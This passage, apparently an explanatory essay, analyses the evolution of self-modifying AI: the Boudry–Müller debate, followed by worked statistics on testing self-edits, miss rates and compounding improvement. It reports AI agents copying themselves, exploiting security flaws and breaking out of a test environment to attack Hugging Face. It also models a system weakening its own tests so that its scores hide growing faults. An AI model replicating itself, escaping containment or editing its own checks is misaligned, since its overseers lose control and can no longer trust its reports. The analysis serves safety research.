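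The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people still firmly direct the evolution of AI, as breeders do with animals. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that people domesticate AI systems much as they domesticated animals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints their summary, in which they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. On that view, designed change is a reason to expect AI to evolve differently from wild organisms.

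Müller and his co-authors draw a different conclusion from the same fact. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think AI systems could evolve faster than organisms by inheriting acquired traits and improving "by design", without waiting for random mutations. They also argue, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate, then find code for them. Both views can be right, because design makes a harmful change less likely but also makes any goal easier to reach, including goals nobody intended.

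They disagree more sharply about whether breeding keeps AI under control. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which had little effect on their ability to manage the herd. Müller and colleagues object that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example is weak, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. An agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to cause trouble, even without a drive to dominate.

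Boudry has a better case on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and colleagues cite it as a step towards an ecosystem, but he points out that people chose the coding tests that supplied its selection pressure. They also argue that open models, which anyone can copy and modify, have too many selectors to resemble husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different preferences produced the medieval crop varieties, and that nobody calls this natural selection in the wild.

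In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues returned to the limits of testing and argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers bred animals for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour, without knowing about genetics. He agrees that this carries some risk. But a breeder who produced a dangerous dog usually found out from that dog, and the harm was limited. The comparison is less reassuring if a failure is rare, passes to thousands of running copies and does great damage when it occurs.

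The two sides are partly describing different things when they discuss deception. Boudry argues that deceiving people doesn't serve a language model's own interests, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He also notes that companies retrain models that deceive, which selects against the trait. In Harris's terms, he is claiming that deception lowers fitness, which is plausible when testers detect it. But if undetected false answers earn higher scores, and developers use those scores to choose which version to build on, deception can spread even if the model has no interests.

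Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not arise by evolution, but say it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Commenters on Boudry's essay raised the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The attack is evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of agents, but not yet of wild evolution, which would need copies that reproduce, inherit changes and compete over many generations.

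Rana and Singh propose to measure how close a system is to that point by checking whether it can create new instances of itself, pass on its memories or code, vary them, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. A system that meets all five conditions has what they call a functional evolutionary loop, however intelligent it is. They recommend forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These limits are easier to enforce than a maximum rate of self-modification, because a company can see whether an agent has rented a server but not how many of its changes are harmful.

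Boudry agrees that people should not release self-replicating agents, but expects that someone eventually will. He thinks defenders could contain these agents, as they have contained computer viruses. Müller and colleagues are more worried that any imperfect control would favour the variants best able to evade it, much as ribavirin favoured polioviruses that resisted it.

Such a lineage would come closest to Eigen's original problem, because nobody would restore its lost versions and its copies would compete with one another. But its programs could still copy themselves exactly and check the result, which Eigen's molecules could not, so copying errors alone would be unlikely to destroy it. It could fail by redesigning itself badly, but if some copies stayed unchanged and kept spreading, they would serve the same purpose as Harris's locked programs.

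## How often and how boldly to self-modify: a worked estimate

The developers of a self-modifying AI system, or the system itself, must decide how many edits to make before each test and how large each edit should be. The small model below combines the earlier results into a rough estimate. Both the model and its inputs are illustrative.

### How many edits to test together

Suppose each edit is harmful with probability *h*, independently of the others, and harmless edits all bring the same average gain. Developers test edits in batches of *k* and keep a batch only if none of its edits is harmful. If the test never misses a harmful edit, the expected gain per test is proportional to

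k(1 − h)^k

This has the same shape as Orr's formula for the speed of adaptation, and it peaks near k = 1/h. With *h* at 0.1, the best batch has 9 or 10 edits, and each test adds 3.5 edits to the system on average, compared with 0.9 when edits are tested one at a time. With *h* at 0.02, the best batch has 49 or 50 edits, and each test adds about 18. More than 60% of batches fail at both of these best sizes, so if tests are scarce, a developer whose batches nearly always pass is testing too few edits at a time.

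As with mutation rates, making too many changes at once is worse than making too few. When *h* is 0.1, a batch of 45 changes gives 11% of the maximum gain, while a batch of two gives 46%. A developer who doesn't know *h* should therefore start with small batches.

The formula leaves out the work of writing edits. If writing an edit takes a tenth as much work as a test, the best batch size falls from 9 or 10 to 6, or to 3 if it takes as much work as a test. Developers can also retest the edits of a failed batch one by one, as the economist Robert Dorfman proposed for blood samples in 1943. With *h* at 0.1 and batches of four, this takes 0.59 tests per edit and keeps every harmless edit. Retesting fails when two edits do harm only in combination, since each passes alone.

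Keeping a batch only if nothing in it is harmful is stricter than the common practice of keeping any edit that raises the agent's average score. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied that looser rule to agents that edit their own written instructions, using four language models and five benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve. An edit can break tasks and still raise the average, for example by fixing 11 and breaking 10.

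Wang and colleagues instead compared the old and new versions task by task. They accepted an edit only if it fixed more tasks than it broke by a margin unlikely to arise by chance, and if the share of broken tasks stayed under a cap. For example, eight fixes and no breakages would be convincing evidence, but five fixes and three breakages would not. This reduced the damage in 19 of the 20 settings and raised final scores by 8.7 points on average. But the statistical guarantee covers only one comparison at a time, so mistakes can still add up over a long series of edits.

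### How many harmful edits a test can miss

Real tests make two kinds of mistake. Let *b* be the share of edits that help, *g* the gain from each, and *ℓ* the loss from a harmful edit. The test wrongly rejects a share *a* of the helpful edits and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. Edits tested singly then improve the system on average only if b(1 − a)g is larger than hmℓ, which means

m < b(1 − a)g / (hℓ)

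Suppose 10% of edits help, 30% do harm, the test rejects a fifth of the helpful ones, and gains and losses are the same size. The test can then miss up to about 27% of the harmful edits before self-modification makes the system worse on average. This limit doesn't depend on the number of edits. Above it, every additional edit does harm on average, and editing less often only slows the decline.

The limit falls to about 5% if a harmful edit does five times as much damage as a helpful one does good. It falls just as far if only 2% of edits help, which becomes more likely as a system improves and fewer improvements remain. A test that was good enough for an early version may therefore be too lax for a later one.

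Making a test stricter lowers *m* but usually raises *a*. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports both effects in small language models that revised their own prompts. In one experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models kept any edit that raised their score on 40 problems. They accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. In an audit on 120 other problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

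The study's alternative treats each comparison as a series of bets, with a stake that starts at 1. The stake grows by 50% whenever only the new version solves a problem and halves whenever only the old one does. The edit passes if the stake reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the new version is no better. With this rule, the models accepted less than one edit per run on average. But when an improvement worth about 18 points was available, the stricter rule gained only 14 points on average, while the simple rule gained all 18 and let in some harmful edits. Each setting had only three to five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

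Accepting some bad edits can be more efficient than keeping them all out. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with statistical evidence, and limits the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful edit to, say, 5% over a whole series of edits. In 2,000 simulated series of changes to a numerical program's settings, this strict procedure accepted no bad edits, while a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one in 76.5% of the series. But the program's final success rate was 77.7% with the strict procedure and 75.8% with the quick check, and the strict procedure needed about nine times as many task comparisons. In another set of simulations, the strict procedure finished behind a looser one because it missed more useful edits.

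### Losses too small to see

A test's miss rate also depends on how much harm an edit does. If a system succeeds on 70% of a 500-task test, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500)

or about 2 points. An edit that costs 0.2 points is invisible at that level of noise. If two versions take separate tests of this size, the one that is 0.2 points worse still gets the higher score about 47% of the time. The test therefore misses 47% of such harmful edits, and it also rejects 47% of equally small helpful ones. With the same shares of helpful and harmful edits as before, the miss rate would have to be below 18%, so the system gets worse. If the losses add up, 200 accepted edits of this kind cost 40 points and take the success rate from 70% to 30%.

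Test noise corresponds to genetic drift in Lynch's hypothesis. However, using ten times as many test tasks reduces the noise only about threefold, whereas a population ten times as large lowers the drift barrier tenfold.

Each version needs about 420,000 independent tasks for a loss of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors of the difference between versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on shared tasks, the variance of the difference per task is usually close to p(1 − p), where *p* is the success rate. That is half the variance for separate tasks, so giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the requirement to about 210,000.

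Some of the remaining noise occurs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Wang found that this part of the standard error was about six times as large as the part due to the choice of tasks. If that ratio held here, running every task 36 times would cut the number of tasks needed from 210,000 to about 11,000, but each version would make about 410,000 runs, so this would not save computing power.

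Ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input is much easier to check. If an edit breaks one of 500 tasks and changes nothing else, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points and the developer can see which task failed.

### Larger tests, older baselines and wider margins

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many tasks. Wu and colleagues give a number of shared tasks that is always enough to confirm an improvement of size μ:

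n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here α is the chance of accepting an edit that doesn't help, and β is the chance of missing one that does. To keep the total risk of accepting an unhelpful edit at 5% over an unlimited series of tests, they suggest setting α to 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the *k*th test. That is 2.5% for the first test and about one in 800,000 for the 200th. With β at 20%, detecting an improvement of 0.2 points takes about 5 million tasks in the first test and about 12 million in the 200th. An improvement of 2 points takes a hundredth as many tasks in each case. Guarding against errors over a long series of edits therefore adds far fewer tasks than looking for very small effects does.

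Comparing the current version with an old one takes much less testing. If each of 29 edits lowers the score by 0.2 points, the total loss is 5.8 points, which is two standard errors of the difference on a 500-task test. The developer then knows that something went wrong, but has to find the bad edits or discard all 29. The developer also needs an old version that still runs, such as one of the locked copies in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

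If each version is compared only with the last and is allowed to be slightly worse, every update can pass while the software deteriorates. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jean Feng and colleagues on medical prediction software, where this is called "bio-creep".

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a two-gate rule that excludes small losses altogether. At the first gate, the new version's error rate on a set of validation tasks must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for noise and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. At the second, the new version must belong to a family of designs, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. Capacity is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way, so a family with a high capacity can fit noise more easily. Apart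 from a constant factor,

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where *n* is the number of validation tasks and δ is the chance that the noise exceeds ε.

A set of 1,024 designs has a capacity, K, of at most 10. With 500 tasks, δ at 5% and the constant set to 1, ε is 16 points, so an edit would have to cut the error rate by more than 32 points to pass. That is impossible for a system that fails only 30% of its tasks. Reducing the noise allowance, 2ε, to 2 points takes about 130,000 tasks. If an edit can change every weight in a large neural network, K can be in the billions, and no realistic test is large enough. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than such worst-case formulas predict.

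The rule also limits how many edits a system can accept. Every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least τ, unless the noise exceeds its allowance. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best design in the family has a 10% error rate, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most ten edits. The developer can use the same validation tasks for all of them, as long as nobody uses the results to choose the family or the thresholds.

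The table compares these options. The first three rows give the number of tasks needed to detect losses of 0.2 points per edit, and the last row gives the number needed to make 2ε equal 2 points.

| Method | Tasks per version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version on separate tasks | 420,000 | The test is enormous |
| Compare with the previous version on shared tasks | 210,000 | The test is still enormous |
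| Compare with the version from 29 edits ago | 500 | It doesn't identify the bad edits |
| Two-gate rule with K = 10 | 130,000 | It rejects every gain under 2 points |

Regular comparison with an old version is the only option in the table that most developers have the resources for. They can also check each edit task by task, which catches the larger faults immediately.

### A small patch and a redesign

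Under the earlier condition for aimed steps in Fisher's model, either kind of edit helps only if it is shorter than 2*zc*, where *z* is the distance from the best design and *c* measures how well the edit is aimed. At a distance of 1, a patch of length 0.1 helps if *c* is above 0.05, while a redesign of length 1 helps only if *c* is above 0.5.

| Aim (*c*) | Distance left after the patch | Distance left after the redesign |
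|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The redesign is better only if the aim is good. Even then, a series of patches can get closer to the optimum, because the designer can re-aim each one from the new position. With *c* at 0.6, ten patches of length 0.1 leave a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.89 after one redesign of the same total length. But the patches may need ten tests instead of one.

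At a distance of 0.2, the patch helps if *c* is above 0.25, but the redesign overshoots and does harm even with perfect aim. A system stuck on a local peak may still need the redesign, because single patches can't free it.

Test noise also favours larger edits, as drift does in Kimura's argument. A 500-task test can detect a change of 6 points but not one of 0.2. Developers can partly avoid choosing between small edits and measurable ones by testing related patches together, so that the total effect is large enough to measure, while keeping the ability to undo each patch separately.

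### Where the estimate could fail

The batch calculation assumes that faults are independent. If *h* is still 0.1 but there is a 5% chance that one mistaken belief spoils the whole batch, the remaining independent risk is 5.3% per edit, and the best batch grows from 9 or 10 edits to 18 or 19. Checks can share mistakes too. In the earlier example, all of them missed the same 5% of faults. That 5% is well below the 27% limit, but if a harmful edit does six times as much harm as a helpful one does good, the limit falls to 4.4%, and adding more checks of the same kind can never meet it.

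Rollback can't undo every kind of harm. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version may not recover spent resources or missed opportunities. An agent can also damage other people's systems while developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Suppose one harmful edit in 1,000 does permanent damage during testing, whether or not the developers later reject it. With a miss rate of 10% and the earlier inputs, the average edit gains 0.05*g* before counting this damage. If the permanent damage from one such edit is more than about 167 times as large as the gain from a helpful edit, self-modification does more harm than good on average. Developers can prevent such damage by isolating the test environment better, but not by making the test more accurate.

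The miss rate may not stay constant either, especially if the system can edit its own tests. If it starts at 10% and 17 edits each raise it by one percentage point, it passes the 27% limit. The scores may not fall, because the weakened tests produce them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin state that their guarantee holds only if the gates stay fixed or if every change to them preserves the cap on capacity, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to check the gates themselves.

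Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of risk already taken in a protected layer that the system's edits can't reach. Any change to that layer needs a separate justification. This protects *m*, but it also keeps the system from improving its own tests, which may become outdated as its tasks change.

### Compounding gains and accumulating errors

A lineage can avoid accumulating faults and still improve slowly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates when improvements build on one another. Better AI makes research on the next system more productive, but each further advance is harder to find. He compares the two effects in a reproduction number:

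R = (strength of the feedback × share that reaches the next system) / rate at which progress gets harder

A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. With a feedback strength of 3, a share of 80% and a hardening rate of 2, R is 1.2.

Crossing this threshold doesn't necessarily cause an obvious takeoff. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and then falls below 1 again as progress gets harder. The system still reaches his illustrative threshold for general AI in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. He chose most of the inputs for illustration, because existing data don't measure the strength of the feedback or how fast research gets harder.

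Burtsev's threshold differs from an error threshold because capability in his equation never falls. A system with R below 1 still improves, while one past an error threshold loses abilities. A lineage could also have R above 1 on its test scores while faults accumulate in abilities that nobody tests.

A waiting period between models affects the two problems differently. It slows compounding by lengthening the development cycle, but doesn't change R. When research is very fast, an extra gain grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ per year, where τ is now the length of the cycle in years. With R at 1.2 and a half-year cycle, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Adding the full 60-day wait that Amodei recommended to each cycle would raise that minimum to 2.5 years. The wait would reduce faults per version only if developers used the time for testing.

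Stricter tests can lower R because they may also reject good edits. If the share of the feedback that reaches the next system fell from 80% to 60%, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and gains would stop compounding. A laboratory that wants to keep R above 1 has a reason to loosen its tests, even though that lets more harmful edits through.
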